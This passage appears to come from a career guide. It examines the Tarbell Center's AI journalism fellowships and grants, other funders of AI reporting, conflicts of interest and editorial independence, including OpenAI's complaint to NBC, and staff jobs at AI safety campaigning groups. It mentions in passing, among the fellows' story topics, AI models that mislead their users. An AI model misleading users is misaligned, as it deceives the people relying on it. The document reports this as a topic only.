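More than 950 people applied for the five full-time places in 2023, an acceptance rate of about 0.5%. Tarbell placed three of the five at TIME and one at Coda, and supported the fifth, Yasmin Rafiei, as a freelancer for the New Yorker. TIME then hired Anna Gordon, who expected to cover global development, and Semafor hired Mathias Hammer, who expected to cover nuclear policy and national security. Will Henshall got philanthropic funding to report on risks from AI. These were good results for people starting out, but only Henshall was going on to cover AI.

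By September 2025 the Tarbell Center had made 25 placements of early-career journalists. They include Rocket Drew at The Information, Aisha Down at the Guardian, Harry Booth at TIME, Vincent Chow at the South China Morning Post, Nilesh Christopher at the Los Angeles Times and Jakub Kraus at Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The center reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets.

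The 42% figure leaves out some alumni who are doing reasonably well: those who freelance, those who have stayed at their host newsroom for another 12 months with Tarbell still paying, and those who have taken jobs outside journalism that Tarbell considers valuable. It therefore understates how many fellows are still reporting. It also overstates how many newsrooms now pay for an AI reporter, because it can include people like Gordon and Hammer, whose jobs were on other subjects.

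The figure is also based on a small group. Tarbell did not publish the count, but with no more than 25 placements it could be five people out of 12, eight out of 19 or ten out of 24. In the first case, one person changing jobs would move the result by eight percentage points. The smaller totals are more likely, because the 16 fellows of 2025 were only starting their placements that month and were not yet alumni.

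When Tarbell was raising money for its 2024 class, it estimated a 60% chance that, five years later, at least 20% of the fellows would be working at a major newsroom and devoting at least 20% of their writing to AI. The 42% looks good by that standard, though the forecast was for five years later and counted only fellows writing about AI.

Nobody has published a comparison of Tarbell's fellows with the applicants it turned down. Anyone who beats 950 applicants has a good chance of getting a newsroom job without the fellowship. Tarbell could get a fair estimate of what the fellowship adds by following the 20 or 30 candidates rejected in the last round and comparing the share in similar jobs two years later with the share of fellows.

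The extensions matter because, after the layoffs, an editor may like a fellow's work but have no salary to offer in May. In 2025 Tarbell was open to funding extensions of up to 24 months where both sides wanted one, and the current terms allow for an additional year. An extension gives the fellow more time to wait for a vacancy, but it can also delay the newsroom's decision about whether to pay for the beat itself.

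### Grants, residencies and Transformer

Reporters can get Tarbell grants for single pieces of work without becoming fellows. *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2025) gave the range as $1,000 to $15,000. By January 2026 the ceiling was $20,000, and freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world could apply, according to *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026). The grants can pay for the journalist's own time, which is usually a freelancer's largest cost. On the arithmetic above, a $10,000 grant would raise the pay for a $4,000 investigation to $7,000 a month.

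By September 2025 Tarbell had funded more than 25 such projects. They include an investigation of the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico, an MIT Technology Review series on AI's demand for energy, and a Le Monde article on how to evaluate the safety of AI models, which ran around the time of the 2025 Paris AI summit. Only the Le Monde article is about testing models for danger, so reporters can win grants without writing about catastrophe.

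Through its residencies, Tarbell pays senior writers to pursue long investigations, explore starting something of their own, or learn about AI. Three people had held one by September 2025. Nathaniel Popper, formerly a technology correspondent at the New York Times, spent six months researching AI and then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Yi-Ling Liu, formerly China editor at Rest of World, reported on AI in China. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at the Economist, began a residency in 2024 and stayed on at Tarbell to build up Transformer.

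Transformer is Tarbell's own publication, so its journalists work for a grant-funded nonprofit rather than a company that depends on subscriptions. It writes for decision-makers in government and industry. In September 2025 it had just over 6,000 subscribers, and Tarbell wanted to reach 40,000 with a staff of five. That is a small readership by newspaper standards, but the New York Times, the Financial Times and Politico have all cited it, and a specialist outlet can matter if the right few hundred officials read it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French AI safety organisation, called the newsletter "critical epistemic infrastructure for the community", though he belongs to that community, which already agrees the subject is urgent. Reporters can also sell freelance work to Transformer, and Swant has written for it.

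In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund newsrooms directly. A year earlier it had been planning a $500,000 pilot, and it now intends to give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The grants can pay for new reporting teams, investigative units, new outlets and series, among other things (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Priorities include scrutiny of the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy in the US, UK and EU, reports of AI incidents, developments in China, and the effect of AI on jobs. Recipients make all editorial decisions. The current round closes on 11 December.

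The larger of the first two grants, $480,000, went to "Machine Gods", a free video podcast that comes out twice a week. Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the former hosts of "Hard Fork", make it in partnership with NPR, the American public radio network. Tani reported that NPR's Power and Influence desk gets a further $250,000 to expand its coverage of how AI intersects with politics and money. If a reporter costs a newsroom $125,000 a year with benefits, the $250,000 would pay for two reporters for one year.

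*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says future grants are expected to range from $50,000 to $500,000, with a few multimillion-dollar ones possible. It also says Tarbell gave about $400,000 over the previous four years. That figure is too low to cover all of Tarbell's programmes, since sixteen fellows on $50,000 each would have cost twice as much in a single year.

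Tarbell chooses its fellows together with the newsroom, but with an institutional grant from the new fund, the newsroom gets the money, writes the job description and hires whom it likes. Job seekers will therefore find the vacancy on the newsroom's own careers page, and the listing may not mention Tarbell. An experienced reporter who would never apply for a fellowship could end up in one of these posts.

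### Other funders and other subjects

Two other programmes fund AI reporting on different terms. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Fellowship supports one project by a reporter who stays in their current role. Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence programme, whose 2026 class is mentioned above, pays freelancers an income for six months.

| | Tarbell, 2027–28 | Pulitzer Center, 2026–27 | Omidyar Network, winter 2026 |
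|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 12 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Money | $75,000–135,000 | Up to $25,000 | $50,000, of which $2,000 is for travel |
| Main use | The reporter's pay | Costs of one project | A freelancer's living costs |
| Workplace | A host newsroom | The reporter's own outlet, or freelance | Freelance |
| Money comes from | Mainly Coefficient Giving | MacArthur and Ford foundations, Humanity AI, Omidyar and others | Omidyar Network |
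| Main subjects | AI companies, policy and severe risks | Effects on communities, surveillance, data centres | Power of technology companies, work, schools |

The Pulitzer money covers reporting and outreach costs, not a salary. Up to $20,000 goes on reporting, including records requests, travel, data analysis and some stipends, and $5,000 on bringing the findings to an audience. Fellows attend a monthly meeting of up to two hours and write up their methods so that other newsrooms can repeat the work. From this year, each fellow must also carry out an "impact plan", such as working with video creators, making a zine for a local library or holding discussions with officials. This is closer to advocacy than most reporting jobs, although fellows are spreading their findings rather than asking for a particular law.

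The programme supported 35 journalists on five continents before its current class of nine, who report for outlets such as El Espectador in Colombia, The Wire in India and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London. The Pulitzer Center says earlier fellows' work prompted new legislation in Brazil and uncovered evidence that lawyers used in court. The programme reaches much more widely outside rich countries than Tarbell, whose placements depend on the right to work in one of three places.

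The two organisations also disagree about what matters. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". The centre wants reporting on what AI is doing to people now. Some company executives do talk about extinction, but so do campaigners and researchers who want governments to restrain those companies, and the accusation doesn't fit them. Tarbell is still the better choice for a reporter who wants to write about loss of control over AI systems, and the Pulitzer Center is better for one who wants to investigate a welfare algorithm. A good proposal on lobbying, energy use or jobs could go to either.

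Omidyar Network's residency gives a freelancer the most freedom. Reporters keep full editorial control and are not placed with a host organization. The listing *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)* advertised up to five places at $8,000 a month, but Omidyar took nine people. In an earlier round the residents were contractors without benefits, so an American would have had to buy health insurance out of the stipend. Omidyar's *Tech Journalism Fund* also makes smaller awards of $5,000 to $25,000 for single reporting projects that take a lot of time and resources.

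Some "AI fellowships" in journalism pay people to build AI tools for newsrooms rather than to report on AI. OpenAI has put another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, into a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). When ProPublica joined the programme, it set out to hire an engineer for two years to explore how machine learning could help its reporters sort tips from the public.

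### Does the fellowship produce better reporting?

The most specific praise for Tarbell's fellows comes from someone they interview, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research. Hobbhahn wrote in September 2025 that the fellows are often less experienced than other journalists who call, but often ask better questions. Hobbhahn said they read the paper beforehand, press on the limitations of the work, and write articles with far fewer factual errors than Hobbhahn is used to. Hobbhahn added that "better" did not mean the fellows shared Hobbhahn's opinions.

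Researchers are well placed to spot mistakes in articles about their own work, so Hobbhahn's impression is some evidence. But it is one person's impression, not based on a count of errors, and he liked the programme enough to recommend a $10,000 donation. Sources are also poor judges of what an article left out. Hobbhahn could tell whether a fellow had described an Apollo experiment correctly, but a sceptic such as Melanie Mitchell could better judge whether the article made too much of it. An editor could test the claim more thoroughly by asking outside experts to mark the errors in a mixed set of articles with the bylines removed.

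Marcus Abramovitch, who also gave money, had a doubt about cost. Tarbell wanted to grow very fast, Abramovitch wrote, and had not been "that cost effective" in doing so, though Abramovitch admitted to having done few calculations. (Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had raised on Manifund in September 2026, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX.)

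For 2026 Tarbell planned 20 fellows, five of them senior. At that year's rates their stipends total between $1.35 million and $1.75 million, or $67,500 to $87,500 each. If 42% of them go on to jobs at leading outlets, Tarbell will have spent about $160,000 to $210,000 in stipends for each such job, before paying for training, travel and its own staff. This rough estimate unfairly gives no value to nine months of published reporting, and it ignores the freelancers. But it also assumes that none of the successful fellows would have found these jobs without the fellowship. Whether the price is high depends mostly on that last assumption, which a comparison with rejected finalists would settle, but that comparison is missing.

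Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different doubt in a review that Manifund reproduces. There is plenty of technology reporting, with more every day, and Mowshowitz was unsure that people who want to do it need fellowships. Tarbell answers that a busy technology desk will cover product launches and funding rounds before safety research or Chinese policy, and that most newsrooms can't afford long investigations of AI companies. Both can be right, because the daily news Mowshowitz reads costs less to produce. The case for paying for a six-month investigation is therefore stronger than the case for paying another reporter to write up model releases. Mowshowitz ended up fairly friendly to the fellowships, noting that the sums per person are small and can help someone get on their feet.

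If a newsroom would have hired an AI reporter anyway, a fellowship saves the owner a salary but gives readers nothing extra. That hire is plausible at a prosperous business publication but less so at NPR, which offered 300 buyouts and then moved to cut 30 staff (Press Gazette, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*, 2026) in the same year that it accepted $250,000 from Tarbell. At NPR, the money probably does pay for reporting that would not otherwise exist, and the reporters who do it will need another source of pay when the grant runs out.

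## Editorial independence when an interested party pays

Most funders of reporting on AI have an interest in how AI is covered. Coefficient Giving provides most of Tarbell's money and also funds much of the AI safety work that Tarbell's fellows write about. OpenAI pays for engineers in local newsrooms that also cover the company. Newspapers have long had a similar problem with advertisers, though advertisers don't normally help choose the reporters.

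### How money could bend a story

A funder could influence coverage by telling a reporter what to write, picking reporters who already share its views, or paying only for subjects it cares about. Even if it does none of these things, it could benefit because a reporter who hopes for another grant may avoid annoying it.

Newsrooms have three main safeguards. A firewall is a rule that bars funders from influencing the reporting. A disclosure rule requires the newsroom or the funder to tell readers who paid. Host-newsroom editing means the newsroom's own editors assign, edit and approve a fellow's stories.

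Tarbell uses all three. It has one firewall between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms it pays, according to Abu-Fadel. It names donors who give more than $10,000, and it asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support but doesn't require them to. Report for America has similar rules. Under its *Fundraising Guidelines*, the host newsroom makes every publishing decision, but the organisation names donors of $5,000 or more only when someone asks, and donors can choose to stay anonymous.

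The table shows how far each safeguard works against each kind of influence.

| | Firewall | Disclosure | Host-newsroom editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Blocks it if people keep the rule | Warns readers | Blocks most of it |
| Choice of fellows | No effect | Warns readers | Some effect, since editors interview finalists |
| Choice of subject | No effect | Warns readers | Some effect, since editors can turn down a story |
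| Hope of future money | No effect | Little effect | Little effect, since the newsroom may share the hope |

Direct instruction is the easiest form of funder influence to stop. Someone at Tarbell who wanted a harsher story about OpenAI would have to get it past an editor who doesn't work for Tarbell, and the fellow could expose the attempt. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, which adopts the Institute for Nonprofit News's standard for American newsrooms, gives funders no right to review or influence an article. Kevin Roose, whose podcast "Machine Gods" has a Tarbell grant, told Semafor that Tarbell did not interfere when it worked with Casey Newton's newsletter, Platformer. Roose now benefits from Tarbell's money, so his account is weak evidence, but Tarbell's critics have not produced an example of such an instruction.

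A firewall doesn't affect the choice of fellows, because Tarbell Center screens applicants before editors meet them. Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. But people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what counts as understanding AI. In its 2025 appeal to donors, Tarbell said journalists' scepticism about transformative AI and its dangers was one reason newsrooms would cover the subject with too little urgency, and blamed that scepticism largely on journalists not having studied the evidence. An assessor who believes that could mark down a well-read sceptic in good faith. Whether this has happened is unknown, because Tarbell doesn't publish the views of the people it rejects. Sceptics may also be less likely to apply.

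Funders openly choose subjects, and the profession's rules allow it. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy*, which follows the same national standard as Retraction Watch, says the newsroom may consider donations for coverage of particular topics. Foundations have paid for health and climate reporters on this basis for years. If a technology desk of four reporters takes a Tarbell fellow, it gains a quarter more reporting time, all of it for AI, and its mix of stories changes even if each one is fair. Tarbell wants this change. It told donors that it aimed to support 10,000 stories by 2030 and to have AI treated with at least the urgency of climate change. If AI is as important as Tarbell believes, the extra stories correct a shortage of coverage. A reader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will see them as a distortion, and neither a firewall nor a good editor can settle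 that disagreement.

The hope of future money is the hardest pressure to deal with because nobody has to say anything, since a fellow already knows what the funder cares about. In March, a fellow whose newsroom has no vacancy might badly need Tarbell to pay for an extension, and might find it awkward to propose an investigation of Coefficient Giving. The editor may not push for one either. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived, and an editor who has just lost colleagues has good reason to want to keep a free reporter for longer. Disclosing the funding hardly helps, because readers can't learn from it that a story went unwritten. A funder could relieve some of the pressure by deciding on extensions early, or by letting someone with no stake in the coverage decide.

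### NBC's story about OpenAI

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it. The story also mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of OpenAI's critics. The subpoenas came out of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk and, according to Futurism, went to at least seven nonprofits. Fortune (2025) reported that month that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's SB-53.

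*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding of an article by a Tarbell fellow. OpenAI objected that Tarbell was paying the author, and pointed out that an organisation in the story had helped to fund Tarbell, whose donors include the Future of Life Institute. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection to the article.

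Tani, Semafor's media editor, made the dispute public that December. OpenAI declined to comment. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media stressed that fellows work under the newsroom's editors, but would not discuss the matter on the record. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell accused OpenAI of looking for a conspiracy. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions.

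OpenAI was right that the funding should have been disclosed, because readers would want to know that one of the organisations OpenAI had allegedly tried to silence had helped pay for the reporting. But the complaint, as Tani describes it, was about the funding and did not identify an error in the story, and an undisclosed conflict of interest does not by itself make a story false.

In their replies, Tarbell and the newsrooms mostly denied that anyone had told the fellow what to write. That is probably correct, but they did not explain why the disclosure came late. NBC's editors either didn't know who Tarbell's donors were or didn't think the connection worth mentioning. Because of the delay, the first readers missed the information, and OpenAI could present an ordinary omission as something NBC had hidden.

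Manifund lists one gift from the Future of Life Institute to Tarbell, for $150,000, or about 0.6% of what Tarbell has received since 2022. Disclosure rules have to cover even gifts this small, because readers can't judge whether a connection matters until they hear about it. Manifund lists only 11 funders for Tarbell, so an editor could have checked them against the names in a story in a few minutes.

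Indirect connections are harder to handle. Coefficient Giving funds so many AI safety organisations that a large share of stories on the subject will quote somebody it supports. If every such story carried a long note on funding, readers would soon skip it. A sensible arrangement would be a standing line under the fellow's name identifying the stipend's funder and Tarbell's largest donor, with an extra sentence whenever a donor appears in the story.

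Tarbell's rule covers gifts of more than $10,000, so it does not require Tarbell to name donors who gave that amount or less. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for example, recommended a grant of exactly $10,000 to Tarbell and has also been a source for several fellows. Nothing suggests that he got gentler treatment, but someone reading a fellow's article about an Apollo experiment would have reason to want to know about the grant.

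Personal ties can matter as much as money. Naina Bajekal, who answered Tani's questions for Coefficient Giving, used to be executive editor of TIME, which has had four Tarbell fellows. That is an ordinary career move, and no one has suggested that Bajekal influenced a story, but a firewall between organisations can't remove friendships between the people in them. Tani also tried to consult an expert on nonprofit media ethics, who declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved. In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, a journalism training centre, released a model policy for funders whose staff, board members and donors have ties to the organisations that newsrooms report on, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*.

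Tani concluded that fellows had produced real scoops, including some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but also that, with trust in the media at a record low, editors might hesitate to take in journalists whose pay comes from an organisation with an ideological point of view. Tani disclosed that Semafor had taken in a Tarbell fellow itself and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani gave no reason for ending it.

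The argument about trust is reasonable, but it proves less than it seems to. A newsroom that turns down a fellow may then have no AI reporter, and readers may not trust it more for that. Tani's point is strongest for a newsroom that could pay the reporter itself.

### Whether the stories are different

The conservative Washington Examiner made the most detailed attempt to find bias in the fellows' work, reviewing articles by the 2025 class. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics, and that many of the angles were popular with AI safety advocates in the effective altruism movement. Its examples include chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating in education, bias in AI models, energy use by data centres, and models that mislead their users.

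The review did not compare the fellows with other reporters, so it can't show that the funding made a difference. Most of its examples are standard subjects on the AI beat. Energy use and bias are, if anything, the favourite subjects of people who think the AI safety movement worries about the wrong things. The Examiner also mentions another explanation, that negative headlines attract more readers, but doesn't pursue it. An editor with no outside money would have the same reason to prefer a story about harm. The review also found some favourable stories, such as one by the South China Morning Post fellow about a Chinese company that said AI had made its research more efficient.

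Its other main example is The Argument, an opinion outlet that received $1 million from Coefficient Giving for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The outlet later published pieces hostile to AI companies, including one arguing for a right to sue them. The grant was for other topics, and opinion writers often dislike large technology companies without being paid to, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks to a critic.

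A fairer test would compare newsrooms that got a fellow with newsrooms that wanted one but did not get one, before and after the fellow arrived. Readers who didn't know which articles had outside funding would record each article's topic, its tone towards the company and whether it included a sceptic's view. Counting topics would show whether the newsroom covered severe risks more often. The other measures would show whether it covered the same events differently, which is the more serious accusation. The sample would be small, because Tarbell placed only 16 fellows in 2025.

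Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, avoids part of the problem by stating its point of view. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* sets out some core views, names Coefficient Giving as Transformer's main funder, and says the publication wants to run a range of opinions beyond those views. Readers can take this into account. But many readers of a fellow's article in a general newspaper have never heard of Tarbell, and they depend on the newspaper to disclose the fellowship.

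### OpenAI's money

AI companies also fund newsrooms. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and says Anthropic has not yet begun to give. His *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's cash support for US newsrooms over the last few years at $25 million, almost as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors. One-off gifts push OpenAI's total higher. Some of the $25 million may not have been paid yet, since OpenAI made about $10 million of its cash commitments only in 2026.

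Most of the money goes through intermediaries. In 2023, the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms, received $5 million from OpenAI and another $5 million in credits for its technology. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reported a further $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years. By then, 31 newsrooms had received direct grants.

The Lenfest Institute's fellowship programme began in October 2024 with money from OpenAI and Microsoft. It has put full-time AI engineers into 11 news organisations for two years each. OpenAI is paying for the next round alone, and Microsoft has not decided whether to continue after 2027.

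Lenfest's fellows don't write news, so OpenAI has less chance to shape a particular article than Tarbell would have if it ignored its own rules. At the Philadelphia Inquirer, a fellow built a chatbot that searches the paper's archive. Nieman Lab (2024) reported when the programme started that the Seattle Times planned to use AI to help sell advertising. Lenfest's chief executive, Jim Friedlich, says the programme works best when newsrooms hire the engineers locally, so OpenAI has little say over who gets the job.

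The funding could affect how newsrooms use AI, because much of it comes as credits for OpenAI's own products. The Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. Its technology chief told Nieman Lab, as quoted by Abu-Fadel, "I would much rather do that under these credits than on my own dime." Using the credits is sensible for a newspaper on a tight budget, but it also means that staff build their tools around one company's products and may find it expensive to switch later.

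Hope of future money is a bigger worry here than with a single reporter, because the whole newsroom benefits from the grant. Lenfest has encouraged all 11 organisations to apply again but expects no more than half to get a second grant. An editor considering an investigation of OpenAI that year would know the publisher was competing for OpenAI's money. It helps that Lenfest runs the programme, but OpenAI decides whether to renew it, and Lenfest has its own reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

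Tofel doesn't think newsrooms should refuse money from interested parties. He thinks vetting donors for their politics or business practices makes people doubt that a newsroom could cover the rejected donors fairly, and seems to endorse the rest. He would have accepted money from the Koch family, well-known funders of conservative causes, if they had offered it to ProPublica. His argument is about what newsrooms should remember once they have the money.

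Tofel thinks OpenAI probably sees its grants as marketing, which may win customers and perhaps soften demands for regulation or taxes. Tom Rubin, an OpenAI executive, told Axios that the partnerships serve the company's mission and are not driven by commercial needs. Whatever the motive, credits for OpenAI's own products have commercial value. Some news organisations are also taking money from the AI industry while fighting AI companies in court over the use of their articles to train models.

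Tofel also expects the money to stop. Facebook and Google supported news and then cut that support, and newsrooms that had counted on the money had to replace it. An engineer on a two-year Lenfest contract therefore has reason to ask who will fund the job in the third year.

Tofel asks for more disclosure than many rules require. If OpenAI ultimately paid for a tool or product, he thinks readers should be told about OpenAI as well as the intermediary. A note that mentioned only Lenfest would be accurate but would omit the most important fact. The same standard would require a newspaper with a Tarbell fellow to mention Coefficient Giving. Axios came close to Tofel's standard in its article on the American Journalism Project. At the end, it told readers that OpenAI licenses part of the Axios archive, provides some AI tools and helps pay for Axios's expansion into several cities, but it did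 not give the amount.

Tofel's last and most expensive demand is that newsrooms that take AI companies' money spend a comparable amount on holding those companies to account. That may be unrealistic for a small local newsroom, since a grant for an engineer doesn't pay for an investigative reporter. Tofel has faith in editors' independence but thinks larger gifts bring greater temptation, and wants journalists to point out compromises when they see colleagues make them. Tofel occasionally consults for the American Journalism Project and Lenfest, which gives the warnings some weight but may also make it harder for Tofel to tell newsrooms to refuse the money.

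Tofel is much less worried about individuals who have become rich through AI, because there will be many of them and they will want different things. That reasoning doesn't apply to Tarbell, which depends on one funder. It isn't clear whether OpenAI or Tarbell's donors are the safer source of money. OpenAI has a direct financial interest in the coverage, and in April 2026 it went beyond grants and bought a technology talk show, TBPN. Tarbell's donors mostly have a cause to promote, though some have also invested in AI companies, and their money pays the people who write the stories.

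### The donations Tarbell returned

Donors' other associations can also harm a reporting fellowship. Tarbell returned its Manifund donations over the hiring of Caroline Ellison, and stopped accepting money or advertising its own funding opportunities on the platform. A programme that funds investigations of powerful companies would not want to explain a link to the FTX fraud whenever a company complained about a story.

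Returning the $28,650 cost Tarbell little, since the sum was about 0.1% of what it has received and less than half of the lowest stipend it now offers. The cost may have been higher if Tarbell also lost the matching money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised. Nobody had accused Manifund or its donors of trying to influence a story, so returning the money protected Tarbell's reputation more than its fellows' independence.

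By Tofel's reasoning, the refusal has a drawback, because once a funder has returned one gift over a donor's associations, critics can ask why it kept the others. Tarbell could defensibly reply that it was cutting ties with a platform over a fraud conviction, not judging anyone's politics. But that doesn't resolve the larger conflict over Coefficient Giving's money, which is too important for Tarbell to return. Fellows will have to rely on disclosure and their editors instead.

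### What to ask before signing

An applicant should first ask Tarbell, or any similar funder, for a full list of donors, including those below the publication threshold. They should then ask whether anyone at the funder reads drafts, suggests stories or discusses coverage with fellows during the placement. They could also ask whether a past fellow has published something critical of a major donor, and what happened afterwards, because one published example would be more reassuring than any policy.

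If an extension is possible, the applicant should find out who decides, when, and whether the decision depends on what the fellow has written. A newsroom that plans to hire the fellow should say how likely that is before the placement starts, since a fellow with a realistic chance of a staff job depends less on the funder's goodwill.

The host editor should be able to show the applicant the exact disclosure line, say where it will appear, and name the person who will check each story against the donor list. A fellow can reduce the risk by sending that list to the editor with every draft that mentions an AI company or a campaign group. The fellow should also ask who will respond if a company complains about the funding, because a complaint involving NBC's fellow went to the newsroom instead of to the fellow.

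Finally, the contract should state what happens if the host ends the placement early, as Semafor did, including whether Tarbell would keep paying the stipend while the fellow looked for another newsroom.

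## Staff jobs at campaigning organisations

Campaigning organisations hire people to promote a position, whereas reporters have to keep their funders' opinions out of their work. Campaign jobs cover government affairs, legislative drafting, coalition work, grassroots organising and press. A large group may have a team for each. Encode AI, one of the groups behind California's SB-53, had only three full-time employees in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*), so each had to cover several areas.

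### What each job produces

Government affairs staff, or lobbyists, spend their days meeting legislators' aides and preparing for those meetings. The Center for AI Policy, the Washington group that closed in 2025, held 406 meetings with congressional staff in just under two years, or about four a week. Its lobbyists tried to meet the person responsible for AI in most offices for half an hour each quarter. The group's executive director guessed that an average aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, one meeting would take up all of that time. A lobbyist therefore brings one request and a page or two that the aide can keep.

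Employers want lobbyists who have worked in government. 80,000 Hours ranks a staff job with an elected official or in the executive branch as the best preparation for advocacy, ahead of public relations and communications. The Center's three government relations staff each had at least ten years of experience on Capitol Hill. One had worked for a Florida Republican and another for a Democrat from Silicon Valley, which helped the group get meetings with both parties.

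Legislative drafters write bills, amendments and memos on what a clause would do. The Center persuaded three congressional offices to change their draft bills, for example by giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. None of those bills passed, and advocates in Washington are expected not to name the offices, so a drafter may have little to show the next employer. Most of these jobs suit lawyers or former legislative staff. Technical colleagues advise them on definitions, such as how much computing power makes a model "frontier". In a small group, the lawyer who drafts bills also keeps the organisation within its lobbying limits. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants overestimate how much they need to know about AI itself.

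A coalition manager produces joint letters, lists of endorsements and positions that several groups can defend. Aides often asked the Center's lobbyists what another organisation thought of a proposal, and a lobbyist without an answer lost credibility. The work can bring together people who agree on little else. In 2025, child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups joined to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. People who have campaigned on data privacy, consumer protection or animal welfare already know how to do this kind of work.

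Grassroots organisers recruit and train volunteers and give them tasks such as calling a senator or attending a protest. On an ordinary day, an organiser might build an email list, find a leader for a local chapter and book a room. In February 2025, the Center brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to show congressional staff what dangerous uses of AI look like. Its organiser had more than ten years' experience running volunteer campaigns. People can also learn these skills by working on election campaigns.

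Press officers write releases, supply quotations and brief reporters, though the coverage often doesn't mention their employer. The Center counted 46 articles and broadcasts that quoted or featured it. Candidates are usually former journalists or public relations staff, and one expert told 80,000 Hours that the field urgently needs people who can get media coverage. Some of this work goes to agencies, so an applicant may find the job at a company with many other clients. For example, the press contact on Encode AI's (2025) release welcoming changes to SB-53 worked at an outside firm.

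### Pay

Since mid-2024, Washington DC has required employers to include a salary range in every job advertisement. California requires this only of employers with 15 or more staff, which would exempt a group as small as Encode was in 2025. US nonprofits' tax returns also show what they pay their officers and highest-paid employees, though usually a year or more late.

Salaries can also be estimated, more roughly, from a team's budget. In spring 2025 the Center for AI Policy needed about $1.6 million a year for ten people, and about 93% of that went on salaries and health insurance, or $149,000 a person. If insurance cost $10,000 each and payroll tax took 7.65% of salary, the average salary was about $129,000, more than twice the median for American reporters. But this was an experienced team in an expensive city, and the average doesn't show the gap between a senior lobbyist's pay and a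 junior researcher's. The executive director described the salaries as well below market rate and said that when the group tried offering less in 2024, the applicants had obvious problems.

The AI Policy Institute, which does polling and education on advanced AI, has a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026 and spends about 55% of it on core staff. At the Center's average cost per person, that share would pay for 14 people.

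Government affairs is probably the best-paid of the five functions, because companies recruit from the same small pool of candidates. Meta alone spent $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Organising probably pays least, since many causes train organisers and companies seldom compete to hire them.

### Employers by target and tactic

The main employers differ in whom they try to influence and how. The table lists them alphabetically.

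| Employer | Main targets | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Network | Congress and the executive branch | Lobbying on national security and loss of control |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Congress | Lobbying backed by its own research team |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | US federal government | Lobbying, mainly on the security of AI chips |
| ControlAI | Legislators, initially in the UK | Briefings for members of parliament and public campaigns |
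| Encode AI | State legislatures, Congress and courts | Sponsoring bills, court briefs and youth organising |
| Future of Life Institute | US, EU and UN policymakers, AI companies | Policy work and public safety grades |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Courts and attorneys general | Court briefs, coalition letters and legal defence for whistleblowers |
| The Midas Project | AI companies | Investigations and publicity |
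| PauseAI | The public and legislators | Local groups, protests and constituent lobbying |
| Secure AI Project | State legislatures | Drafting and sponsoring bills |

Two jobs with the same title can involve defending very different positions. PauseAI's American branch wants a global treaty banning the development of superintelligence until people know how to control it. Secure AI Project asks state legislatures for measures such as published safety plans. A lobbyist at Americans for Responsible Innovation may spend one week on protecting children and the next on export controls, because the group covers most of AI policy. (Whether moderate or radical demands work better is a question for a later section.)

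Campaigning organisations also work outside legislatures. When OpenAI wanted to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, advocates briefed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had power over the change. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped organise a joint letter on the safeguards that would disappear, and Encode filed a brief in court. The attorneys general eventually imposed several controls. 80,000 Hours considers campaigns aimed directly at companies less developed than legislative work, and they presumably offer fewer jobs.

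### How the campaign for SB-53 worked

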